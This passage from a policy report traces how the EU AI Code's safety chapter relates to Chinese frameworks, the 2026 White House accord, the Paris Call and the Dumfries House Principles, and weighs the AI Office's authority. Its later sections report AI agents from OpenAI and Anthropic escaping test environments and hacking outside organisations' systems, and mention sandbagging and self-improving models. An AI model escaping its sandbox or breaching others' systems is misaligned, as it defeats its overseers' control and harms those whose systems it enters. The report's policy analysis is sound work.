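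AI45Lab's use of the term "systemic risks" is strong evidence that the chapter was not the main source for its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. On its web page about the framework, the laboratory divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. It reserves the last term for harms that come from the widespread use of AI and its poor fit with social and economic institutions, "beyond the risks directly posed by individual model capabilities". The AI Act ties the term to those capabilities, and someone working closely from the chapter would be unlikely to give its central term almost the opposite meaning.

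The page does not mention the Code. The clearest foreign influence on the laboratory is British, since it ran its evaluations with Inspect, the testing software of the British government's AI institute. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, reported the use of Inspect and described the work as building on global best practice. They also cited Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who saw the laboratory's choice of risks and methods converging with evaluations in Britain and the United States.

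*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), version 1.5 of the laboratory's technical report, was published in February 2026. It covers five risk areas and adds new mitigations. The laboratory calls it an incremental update, with newer models and benchmarks.

### The national framework

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) in September 2024, two months before the Code's first draft. That version already discussed misuse in biology and hacking, as well as loss of control, so the presence of these subjects in both the Code and later versions of the framework is no sign of European influence.

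TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the framework is not binding but could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Carnegie expected those standards to have effects far outside China because Chinese developers are prominent.

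Version 2.0 introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the grade depends on where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The chapter's risk tiers depend mainly on the model itself. A language model might receive a high Chinese grade in a hospital and a low one in a video game, while its tier for biological weapons under the chapter would be the same in both. The grades are closer to the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which also depend on use.

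TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), it keeps the earlier approach of classifying risks, responding with technology and governing comprehensively. The main change is the attention to AI agents, which have their own appendix. In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 warns that models are beginning to improve themselves and that humans may be unable to predict or control the speed and direction of this process. The body of the document has separate guidelines for those who develop, deploy, operate and use AI, whereas the EU Code's safety chapter addresses only developers.

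In practice, the Chinese framework may come to work somewhat like the Code. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators can measure companies against it (reprinted in 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). But regulators in many fields use voluntary guidance this way, so TC260 would not have needed a European example.

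### What Chinese companies have done

No major Chinese developer has signed the Code. The Commission's list of signatories does not include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu or Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE have also joined the domestic commitments, bringing the total to 22 companies. In July 2025, CAICT reports, 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying out their commitments, and CAICT put 43 typical practices on a public website. These include the structure of safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans.

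The commitments have drawn a better response than many voluntary pledges get, but Concordia AI found the disclosures "relatively generic" and of little help in understanding what any single company does. CAICT itself treats verification as future work, and suggests sandbox tests and third-party partnerships to check whether the disclosures are true.

Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments. A reader commented beneath the article that the second round was only a plan for further work, which companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had reported on the first round. The July 2025 text gives the reader some support, because it lists the members of CnAISDA as initiators and lists no company signatories. DeepSeek's absence is therefore poor evidence that it had lost interest.

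Published frameworks are a clearer test. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, the name Zhipu now uses abroad. None of the twelve developers on METR's list of published frameworks is Chinese. Zhipu broke a promise it made at Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba had signed only the Chinese commitments, which do not require a published framework. Elmgren and colleagues judged that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, but added that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

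In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that Zhipu was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages. In October it reported that ByteDance had created a new safety department and, later that month, that Moonshot's Kimi was curbing cyber offence. A staged release would fit the chapter's approach, but also the practice of American developers. The Chinese commitments probably did not prompt the change to Kimi, because Moonshot had not signed them by January 2026.

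State pressure explains some company measures more directly. In a July 2026 notice summarised by the law firm Merits & Tree, the Cyberspace Administration described the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI. Local authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. The regulator praised MiniMax for detecting and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, and DeepSeek for building anomaly detection into its data collection and processing. DeepSeek had promised something close to this in Commitment III, but the regulator presented the measure as part of the campaign, whose main targets included unregistered models, poor content filters and missing labels on AI-generated material.

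### Whether the shared vocabulary matters

An optimistic interpretation is that the common language provides a basis for later agreement. Singer thought that promises by companies in both countries could serve as a temporary arrangement until the American and Chinese governments created a permanent one. The AIIA's earlier pledge shows that voluntary wording in China can become regulation. Elmgren and colleagues similarly argued that good practice can spread through locally developed institutions even when governments cannot agree on a global framework.

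A sceptic could argue that similar words conceal different practices, and the Chinese texts offer several examples. The word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and in 2025 CAICT's partners changed "safety" in the English title of the commitments to a combination of the two. The scientists who met in Beijing used "red line" for things like an AI system copying itself without permission. In CAICT's account of the AIIA's safety benchmark, red lines (红线) are limits that companies must respect to comply with rules on content, data and ethics. A Chinese and a European official could therefore agree that every developer needs red lines but test for different things.

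Both readings are partly true, one of researchers and the other of companies. Researchers in Shanghai and London already use the same software to look for some of the same dangers, which gives them a practical basis for comparing results. The companies have much less in common. They agree that someone should be responsible for safety, that models need testing and that the public should hear about the risks, but the Chinese firms have not committed to a point at which they would stop. Most of the shared vocabulary also came from the Seoul summit, so even if it leads to an agreement, the safety chapter will deserve little of the credit. A better sign of European influence would be a Chinese developer that published thresholds for its models, with forecast dates for reaching them.

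## Templates, ratings and pledges written after the chapter

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer, with gaps for a real company to fill. It cites the safety chapter as its primary source.

### What METR kept and changed

METR based the first version of its document on the Code's third draft and updated it on 13 August 2025, about five weeks after the final text came out. Another version, on 18 November, also drew on California's SB 53. METR put the document in the public domain, so a company can copy it without crediting METR or the EU, which would make the chapter's influence harder to trace.

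The template contains more of the chapter's markers than any company framework discussed so far. It describes the four specified risks in almost the same words as Appendix 1. It also has sections on "similarly safe or safer" models, on estimated dates for reaching higher tiers, and on who is responsible for risk, from oversight to assurance. METR reads the chapter as requiring a framework to describe how the company will carry out Commitments 2 to 6, because the glossary's definitions of risk assessment and mitigation cover all of them. A company that accepted this reading would need a much more detailed framework than the one xAI has published.

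METR had to invent the parts that the chapter leaves to companies. In the August version, a model reaches one of the hacking tiers if it succeeds half the time on security challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The company would need RAND's SL3 security before developing such a model. Before releasing it, the company would have to check the identity of customers who wanted its advanced hacking abilities. METR warned that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the safeguards might not be sufficient.

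METR restored two details that the Code's drafters had dropped: the SL3 label and, in the November version, a set interval for quick tests (every doubling of effective compute). It may have done so simply because it preferred established industry practice, some of which it had helped to create.

In November METR wrote that it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels, although the chapter requires both. It also wrote that the text did not represent its recommendations "absent regulatory requirements". The template is good evidence that companies need help complying with the chapter, but it does little to show that METR finds the chapter's method persuasive.

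The November version shows how the chapter could influence documents written for California. METR says the framework aims to meet or exceed the requirements of both the Code and SB 53, and it cites SB 53's provision on international standards in a footnote.

### The chapter as a yardstick for eight companies

The Future of Life Institute used the chapter to compare companies, including some with no connection to the Code. For the late 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, which grades leading developers, it prepared sheets that describe their published safety frameworks without scoring them. The first column of each sheet summarises the chapter's measures on a topic, and the other columns describe what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published on it.

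Risk modelling, which Measure 3.3 requires, was a common weakness in what companies disclosed publicly. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentioned it in their frameworks but gave neither their methods nor a list of scenarios. Meta included scenarios alongside its thresholds. xAI had worked with outside experts to identify five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, but had not combined them into full scenarios.

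The companies differed more on who was responsible for decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI named the people who decide on a release and gave their boards a role, and OpenAI's board committee could reverse a decision. Meta referred to a leadership team without naming its members, and xAI named no oversight body. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of an audit function in Meta's or xAI's framework. Anthropic and OpenAI provided for audits of their security controls, but the assurance role in Commitment 8 is broader and covers the whole process of managing risk.

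The three Chinese companies had no public framework to compare, but the institute found that Z.ai had 20 to 30 technical staff in its safety teams and a written policy of promptly notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. OpenAI, which had signed the Code, had no written requirement to notify any outside body in that situation. Z.ai had not signed the Code, but its policy on this point was closer to the European approach than OpenAI's. Because Z.ai had no public framework, outsiders cannot tell where its threshold lies.

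The institute took its reference text from the chapter, but probably not the structure of its comparison. Headings such as "identification of unknown risks" and "advisory and challenge" belong to general risk management, and the overall scheme resembles the one SaferAI published in February 2025. These two sheets also leave out the chapter's most specific requirements, such as five samples from each evaluation. They are stricter than the chapter in one respect, because the institute says every signatory "will" designate an audit executive, whereas in the chapter this is one sure way of meeting the measure.

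The chapter is a convenient checklist for this kind of work because it is public and detailed, and its measures are numbered. Stelling and colleagues had already used the third draft in the same way. The institute's choice does not show that the companies in the other columns accept the checklist, and the Chinese developers had never agreed to it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, by then part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). All except Meta and Nvidia had signed the safety chapter.

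The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment through "robust internal controls", and to give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They would also hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls worked, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

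The administration has since added deadlines. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the companies agreed in December to set up internal safety teams and engage outside evaluators by the end of the month. The internal controls and board committees are due by 31 January 2027. In October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House task force overseeing the accord had already told developers to report incidents.

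The board committee and the auditors resemble the oversight and assurance roles in Commitment 8, but both texts probably draw on older practices of corporate financial oversight. Listed companies in the United States have long relied on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board audit committee to keep their accounts accurate. The auditors' model behind the Code's four roles belongs to the same tradition. The terms that the press reported contain none of the chapter's distinctive phrases or numbers.

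The accord is stricter on auditing than the chapter, which calls for outside auditors of a company's process only "where appropriate". But as in Illinois, an auditor may confirm only that a company followed its own rules. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" when models had already hacked into other companies' systems.

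Voluntary testing by the US government is older than either text. In August 2024, before the Code's first draft, Anthropic and OpenAI first agreed to let a federal institute test their models, so the practice cannot have come from the chapter. OpenAI still listed its work with the institute among its safety practices in July 2026. In such voluntary arrangements, government staff examine the model themselves, whereas the chapter's main product is a report that the company writes. But these arrangements give the government no power to stop a release.

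### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn and Sakana AI). The declaration remained open to others, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI.

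*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Developers would disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and support independent evaluation "where appropriate". They would also be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies would share information about serious incidents and try to agree on how to classify them.

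The Call partly resembles the chapter. It covers cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse and loss of control, but not harmful manipulation. It uses the term "systemic risks" twice without defining it. Developers are to work on a governance structure with "defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight", which is close to Commitment 8. But the companies that made the Seoul commitments had already promised to assign roles, responsibilities and resources, so only the independent oversight is new. The Call contains no forecasts, risk tiers or reporting deadlines.

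Surprisingly, the Call does not mention the Code, although its preamble credits five earlier initiatives, including the Seoul commitments and the G7's Hiroshima process. Seven of the ten companies had signed the Code, and the host country is an EU member. The omission cannot be due to ignorance of the Code, because the Call's supporters included SaferAI and LawZero, the organisation of Yoshua Bengio, who helped draft the Code.

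The Call commits its signatories to more openness than the chapter does. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them, whereas under the chapter most such findings go to the AI Office in confidence. Developers also acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from models whose weights are free to download. But the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk.

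The promise of common technical standards "building on existing frameworks" could cover the chapter, though it does not name it. The chapter's contents could plausibly spread through standards, because a harmonised European standard is meant to replace the Code eventually and its drafters will be able to consult the chapter. If an international body then adopted that standard, companies elsewhere could follow European methods without referring to European law. Appendix 3 would be the easiest part to reuse, because its rules for testing models hardly depend on the AI Act.

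### The Dumfries House Principles

The third pledge is about values more than procedure. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that convenes policy discussions, then led confidential talks on a set of principles. The foundation announced the principles on 4 December in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), which names participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon but does not list signatories. Press reports, however, said the companies had signed.

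Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the headings of all ten principles, which range from "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" to sharing AI's benefits and burdens fairly. Each comes with practical implications. For example, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about their health, education or treatment by the courts.

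The principles also call for protecting children and vulnerable adults from manipulation by AI, whereas the chapter's "harmful manipulation" concerns large populations and powerful decision-makers. The two texts share the word because their subjects overlap, and the principles' headings contain no other likely sign of the chapter's influence.

Ditchley wrote that the aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system", so the absence of risk tiers or incident deadlines is unsurprising. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could not keep acting as though they alone decided what happens.

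| | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
| Companies that had signed the safety chapter | Four of six | Seven of the first ten | Five of the six that Ditchley names |
| Main promises | Internal controls, outside audits, board committees | Common evaluation framework, shutdown mechanisms, shared incident reports | Human accountability, prudence, fair distribution |
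| Closest part of the chapter | Oversight and assurance in Commitment 8 | Commitments 3, 8 and 9 | None in particular |
| Likely source of the resemblance | Corporate auditing | Seoul commitments | Not applicable |
| Penalties | None announced | None | None |

### Why companies under the chapter signed vaguer texts

The simplest explanation is that these pledges require little extra from the companies. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. A company that has appointed people to oversee risk for the AI Office can show the same arrangement to the White House.

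The effort of compliance does not explain every company's choice, however. Google had signed the Code and the accord, and its AI laboratory took part in the Dumfries House talks, but it did not sign the Paris Call. Little in the Call would have been hard for a company that already had to report to the AI Office. Google may have disliked the promise of a public repository or preferred not to sign something its own government had declined to join.

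Companies also had domestic reasons to sign the accord. It followed months of alarm over AI models that had hacked into other companies' systems, and Duball described it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Developers that want to avoid a strict law could sign to show that voluntary measures work, while those that want a law could treat the pledge as a first step. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters that it was "a start". The Code could not have served either purpose in Washington, where the administration had attacked it.

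Other governments gain little from a company's promises to Europe. Canada and Japan, for example, cannot read the confidential reports that OpenAI gives the AI Office. A government that wants information about incidents or test results has to make its own arrangement, even with a company that already fully follows the chapter.

Meta signed the accord fourteen months after refusing the Code, and agreed to let an independent auditor examine its controls, so it does not seem to object to outside scrutiny in principle. Under the accord, Meta chooses the auditor and faces no announced penalty, whereas the EU can fine companies that break its rules (Euronews, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026). Meta may also have signed simply because it found a president harder to refuse than the Commission.

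### Whether the chapter fails to travel

A sceptic could conclude from these pledges that the chapter does not transfer outside Europe. Governments and companies had a detailed procedure available, and many of the companies were already following it, but the pledges they wrote were still vaguer and did not cite it. The usual reply is that diplomatic texts are always less detailed than rules. Heads of government do not negotiate over the number of test samples, and a declaration that nine countries can accept within a few weeks will leave out most of what a regulator needs.

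Being a diplomatic text explains why the Paris Call has no numbers, but not why it is weaker than the earlier Seoul commitments on the central question of when to stop. The Seoul commitments were also a brief summit text, yet they included provisions for developers to set risk thresholds and, in extreme cases, to halt, and the Paris Call has neither. The White House accord also shows that a pledge can include firm deadlines if a government wants them.

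The Paris Call does not name the Code, though its preamble names five other initiatives, so brevity does not explain the omission. More likely, the organisers wanted support from countries outside the EU, including an American government hostile to the Code. If so, the drafters may have thought well of the chapter's methods but expected that naming it would lose them support. A government that borrows from the chapter may also have to leave out the credit to get others to agree.

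The sceptic's case is therefore fairly strong for governments, but it does not apply to researchers. METR and the Future of Life Institute used the chapter by name within months of its publication. Their use is easy to document but predicts little about what governments will do, because a researcher can adopt a checklist without anyone's consent or a regulator to apply it.

Governments' next opportunities to borrow from the chapter are practical. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies under the accord have set a January date for control standards. The Paris signatories still have to choose a format for publishing their evaluations. The chapter has usable text for both, in Commitment 8 and in its rules for Model Reports.

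## Whether shared wording shows technical authority

If the auditors under the White House accord borrowed the four risk roles from Commitment 8, that would show that they found the text useful, but not that they trusted the European Commission to judge whether a company's oversight was good enough. Similarly, a company that copies the definition of harmful manipulation may just want a ready-made sentence or to avoid trouble with a regulator.

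### Convening power, legal power and technical authority

The chapter may have spread because of the EU's ability to bring different groups together. Officials, academics and campaigners took part in the drafting alongside the companies that the rules would bind. Anyone can reuse the resulting text, whatever they think of the institution that organised the work.

Shared wording could also reflect legal power. OpenAI published its account of how its practices fit the Code two days before the Commission gained the power to fine it. In *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws (2026) reported the statement as a step taken while enforcement approached. The prospect of a fine is enough to explain the timing.

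A body has technical authority when others defer to its judgement on disputed technical questions because they think it is well placed to judge. A practical test is whether companies or foreign regulators that disagree about a term such as "state of the art" or "similarly safe" accept the AI Office's answer for that reason.

Suppose a developer decides that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with last year's, and releases it without outside evaluators, as the chapter allows in that case. The AI Office disagrees because it thinks the new model's ability to work unattended for several days creates a different kind of risk. If the developer then hires evaluators, it may only be trying to avoid a fine. But a regulator in Japan that adopts the office's reasoning about the same model must have some other motive, because it doesn't face a fine.

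The best evidence therefore comes from people whom the AI Office cannot punish, on questions they would otherwise have answered differently. RAND's work on security comes close to meeting this standard. RAND has no legal power over developers, but Anthropic, Google and the Code's drafters all used its work to decide which attackers a company should be able to stop.

### Reasons to defer to the AI Office

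The drafters included leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected computer scientists in the world. Their reputations give other governments a reason to take the chapter seriously.

The chapter is also more detailed than the other texts that governments have endorsed. The Seoul commitments, the Paris Call and the American state laws all refer to testing or outside evaluation, but none explains how to run an evaluation as fully as Appendix 3 does. Detail makes a text useful to a foreign official who has to write rules quickly, even if some of the details are wrong.

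Access to information is a stronger argument for technical authority than shared wording. The AI Office receives largely unredacted Model Reports from most of the leading developers. An official who reads several companies' analyses of the same biological risk can see which company overlooked a step. Outside researchers cannot make that comparison, and neither can the companies, which see only their own confidential work. The chairs and vice-chairs, whose statement the Future of Life Institute reproduces, expected this "unique information" to be valuable abroad and urged the office to engage "much more actively in international fora".

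Foreign regulators cannot check conclusions based on documents they are not allowed to read. The AI Office would gain authority from its access to these documents only if it published general findings, such as common weaknesses in the companies' risk models, without exposing any one company's secrets.

The office also has staff who take part in the research. Some of them co-wrote *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), published in *Science*, with researchers from RAND, METR, SaferAI, Johns Hopkins, Cambridge and elsewhere. Its acknowledgements include participants in workshops of the AI Office's Network of Evaluators, which suggests regular contact with people who test models for a living. The officials wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper is evidence of their competence, not of the Commission's position.

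One of the chapter's recitals requires signatories to read the chapter "in conjunction and in accordance with any AI Office guidance" on the Act. By signing, a company agrees to defer to the Office's interpretation, but this is little evidence that the company thinks the interpretation is correct.

### Reasons for doubt

Much of the chapter's content came from other sources, including a professional body for auditors, RAND, and the company practices that Stelling and colleagues catalogued. CSIS's argument that the European and American texts developed together also suggests that the chapter was not the only source of their shared wording.

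This is a good reason to doubt that foreign companies are following European ideas, but a weaker reason to doubt the AI Office's judgement. Standards bodies mostly collect methods that others have developed. People rely on them because they choose well between competing methods and keep the resulting standards up to date. The AI Office could earn the same reputation without inventing anything.

A more serious objection is that outside experts drafted the text, but officials now have to interpret it. Bengio's reputation may give the text technical authority, but an official who answers a company's question about it in 2027 does not automatically have the same authority.

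The Code's chairs doubted that the AI Office had enough people. On the day the Commission published the Code, they called for a dramatic increase in funding and staff, and backed a proposal to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also wanted the Commission to recruit more like Britain's AI Security Institute, which has its own head-hunters, pays technical staff well above normal government rates, and hires quickly. The institute had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind even though it has no regulation to enforce. Without similar changes, the chairs warned, much of the available talent would go to the British institute.

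The chairs also worried about the office's foresight. They described its staff as exceptional but few, and so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow the most advanced research and work out what it meant for the office. They recommended a dedicated unit for this, staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on frontier AI. They had an interest in seeing their text well enforced, but they had also worked with the office for nine months, so their account deserves weight.

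The AI Office has since followed some of this advice. According to Mätzler, it has launched a tool for whistleblowers, which the chairs had also requested, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the office presented a review of technological developments to the Act's Advisory Forum, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The chairs had found this sort of work missing, though one presentation falls well short of a foresight unit.

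The office can also call on the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise it on general-purpose AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The panel is still new. It held its second regular meeting, the first in person, on 23 November 2026, almost sixteen months after the duties in Article 55 took effect, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

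Even a much larger office would not know how well these methods work, because nobody yet does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that evidence on the "real-world effectiveness" of AI risk management remains limited. It lists the Code, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and the G7's reporting framework as signs of a trend towards more standardised practice, but does not single out the Code as a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), with contributors from Oxford, MIT, Stanford, SaferAI and Concordia AI, among others, sets out where the field still needs progress to reach consensus. While the evidence is this limited, the AI Office's answer to a disputed question will be an informed judgement that other experts can reasonably reject.

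### Who decides what is state of the art

The gap in the rules is partly deliberate. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, from interface, explains that the Act uses broad terms such as "state-of-the-art" because more specific rules might be obsolete before they took effect. The Code filled in much of the detail, but it also used "state-of-the-art" in several of its central requirements.

Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) tried to fill the gap in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, a memo published in April by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The memo points out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which measures qualify as state of the art, how to settle competing claims, or when new evidence should raise what regulators expect. One of the co-authors, Marta Ziosi, was a vice-chair in the Code's drafting, so the criticism comes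 partly from someone who knows the text well.

Their answer builds on the glossary, which places the state of the art beyond what providers accept as best practice. They reason that providers' acceptance therefore cannot establish the state of the art, and that independent experts, academics and civil society must have a part in the decision. The Future Society, the think tank that co-wrote the memo, adds in a summary, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), that anyone, including a company, can advance the state of the art if their claims stand up to checks such as peer review or independent reproduction.

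Eder and colleagues proposed three criteria, which they based on precedents in EU law:

- **Availability:** companies can already use the measure, even if its inventor withholds some details for security reasons.
- **Proportionality:** the measure strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden, with more demanding measures justified where the risk is high or uncertain.
- **Verifiability:** people outside the company can check the claims made for it.

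The AI Office would look for gaps in current practice, invite evidence from anyone who could fill them, and announce whether a new measure met the criteria. The Scientific Panel would give an opinion on disputed cases. The office would also keep a register of state-of-the-art measures and restrict access to its sensitive details.

Suppose a university team finds a better way to detect sandbagging. At present, a company can read the team's paper and conclude that the method is too new to count. Under the proposal, the team would send its evidence to the AI Office, and the panel could check whether others had reproduced the results. If the office then added the method to the register, a company that still used an older test would have to explain why.

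A process like this would make the office's answers easier to trust, because others could examine the reasons for them. However, the proposal leaves the final assessment with the AI Office, whose capacity the chairs had questioned. Methods that work only with full access to an unreleased model will also be difficult to verify, since few outsiders have that access. The memo is advice to the Commission, which does not have to follow it.

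### How the Commission interprets the chapter

The European Commission's report on Commitment 8, published on 28 October 2026, gives detailed guidance on that single commitment. The Commission's catalogue lists DG CNECT, its directorate-general for digital policy, as the author and names no individuals. The AI Office is part of DG CNECT.

The report covers how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which divides responsibility for risk among four roles, because that measure most needs clarification. It uses the usual methods of legal interpretation, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*, the
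latter of which means that courts read a rule so that it has a practical effect. The commitment's other two measures cover resources and risk culture. The report sets priorities for all three measures and provides a checklist for assigning the four roles.

Most of this is legal skill, and few would dispute that the Commission can interpret a European code. The report's description of good risk management draws on other safety-critical industries. The checklist could still gain some technical authority if people outside Europe began to rely on it. Illinois, for example, will require annual audits from 2028, and an auditor there might want a detailed description of good oversight. If auditors chose the Commission's checklist over the alternatives, that would be better evidence of authority than any signatory's compliance.

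The Signatory Taskforce offers a more direct test, because companies discuss the chapter with the AI Office there. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the office explained how data on the use of released models can improve risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

The participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company accept more risk than it otherwise would because competitors are already releasing potentially unsafe models. The AI Office told them to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The chapter leaves each company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the AI Office was interpreting the chapter rather than repeating an explicit rule.

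Some signatories also had reason to dislike this answer. Anthropic had rewritten its policy in February around the argument that a careful developer gains little by pausing alone. Google's framework takes account of the risk that other public models already pose. Anthropic's version 3.4 and Google's version 3.1 both predate the meeting, so neither shows how the company responded. If both companies later narrowed these provisions for all their models and adopted the office's reasoning, that would be good evidence of technical authority. A change confined to a European compliance document would be weaker evidence, since the company might only be trying to avoid a fine.

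A revision of the Code would test the same thing on a larger scale. The European Commission's first two-yearly review is due by the summer of 2027, and the AI Office may propose a streamlined process for updates. The chairs had asked for more, including emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. Because each signatory can refuse a new version, the office will have to persuade companies to accept any stricter requirement. But it is in a stronger position than an ordinary adviser, because a company that refuses must still comply with the Act.

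### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Until then, its approach had been very cooperative, according to Mätzler. Zhang Ying's Chinese legal commentary on unreleased AI models, *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), put the number of recipients at more than 30. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

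The most difficult cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents got out of their test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. Constantin reported that the companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told the Scientific Panel that the office's first requests covered security, particularly whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

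On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

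These cases raise the question of how secure a test environment must be when the model inside it is good at hacking, which the chapter does not answer precisely. A company could disconnect the environment from the internet, but an evaluation of a hacking agent may be less realistic without a network to attack. Developers, their outside evaluators and government institutes all face this problem and could use a convincing answer from the AI Office.

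### The dispute over research

The Commission may never decide that question, because some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the cases raised doubts about whether the law applies to models that escape during testing.

The case for exempting models before release begins with two definitions in the Act. The definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The definition of a provider refers to placing a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. Zhang argued that, together, these definitions mean the duties to test a model, report serious incidents and maintain security begin when the model is released. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before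 a model's release, but not testing "in real world conditions".

According to the law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, Recital 97 of the Act leaves purely internal models outside the Act if they are not essential for providing a product or service and do not affect individuals' rights. A company that never sold its model might still fail the second condition if its agent gained access to people's personal data.

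Andrš (2026), however, argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply to models that a company never releases. This matters in OpenAI's case because the company said an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. Andrš also pointed to the growing use of internal models to develop new AI. If the Act applied only once a model was released, companies could use their most capable systems for that purpose without any of its safeguards.

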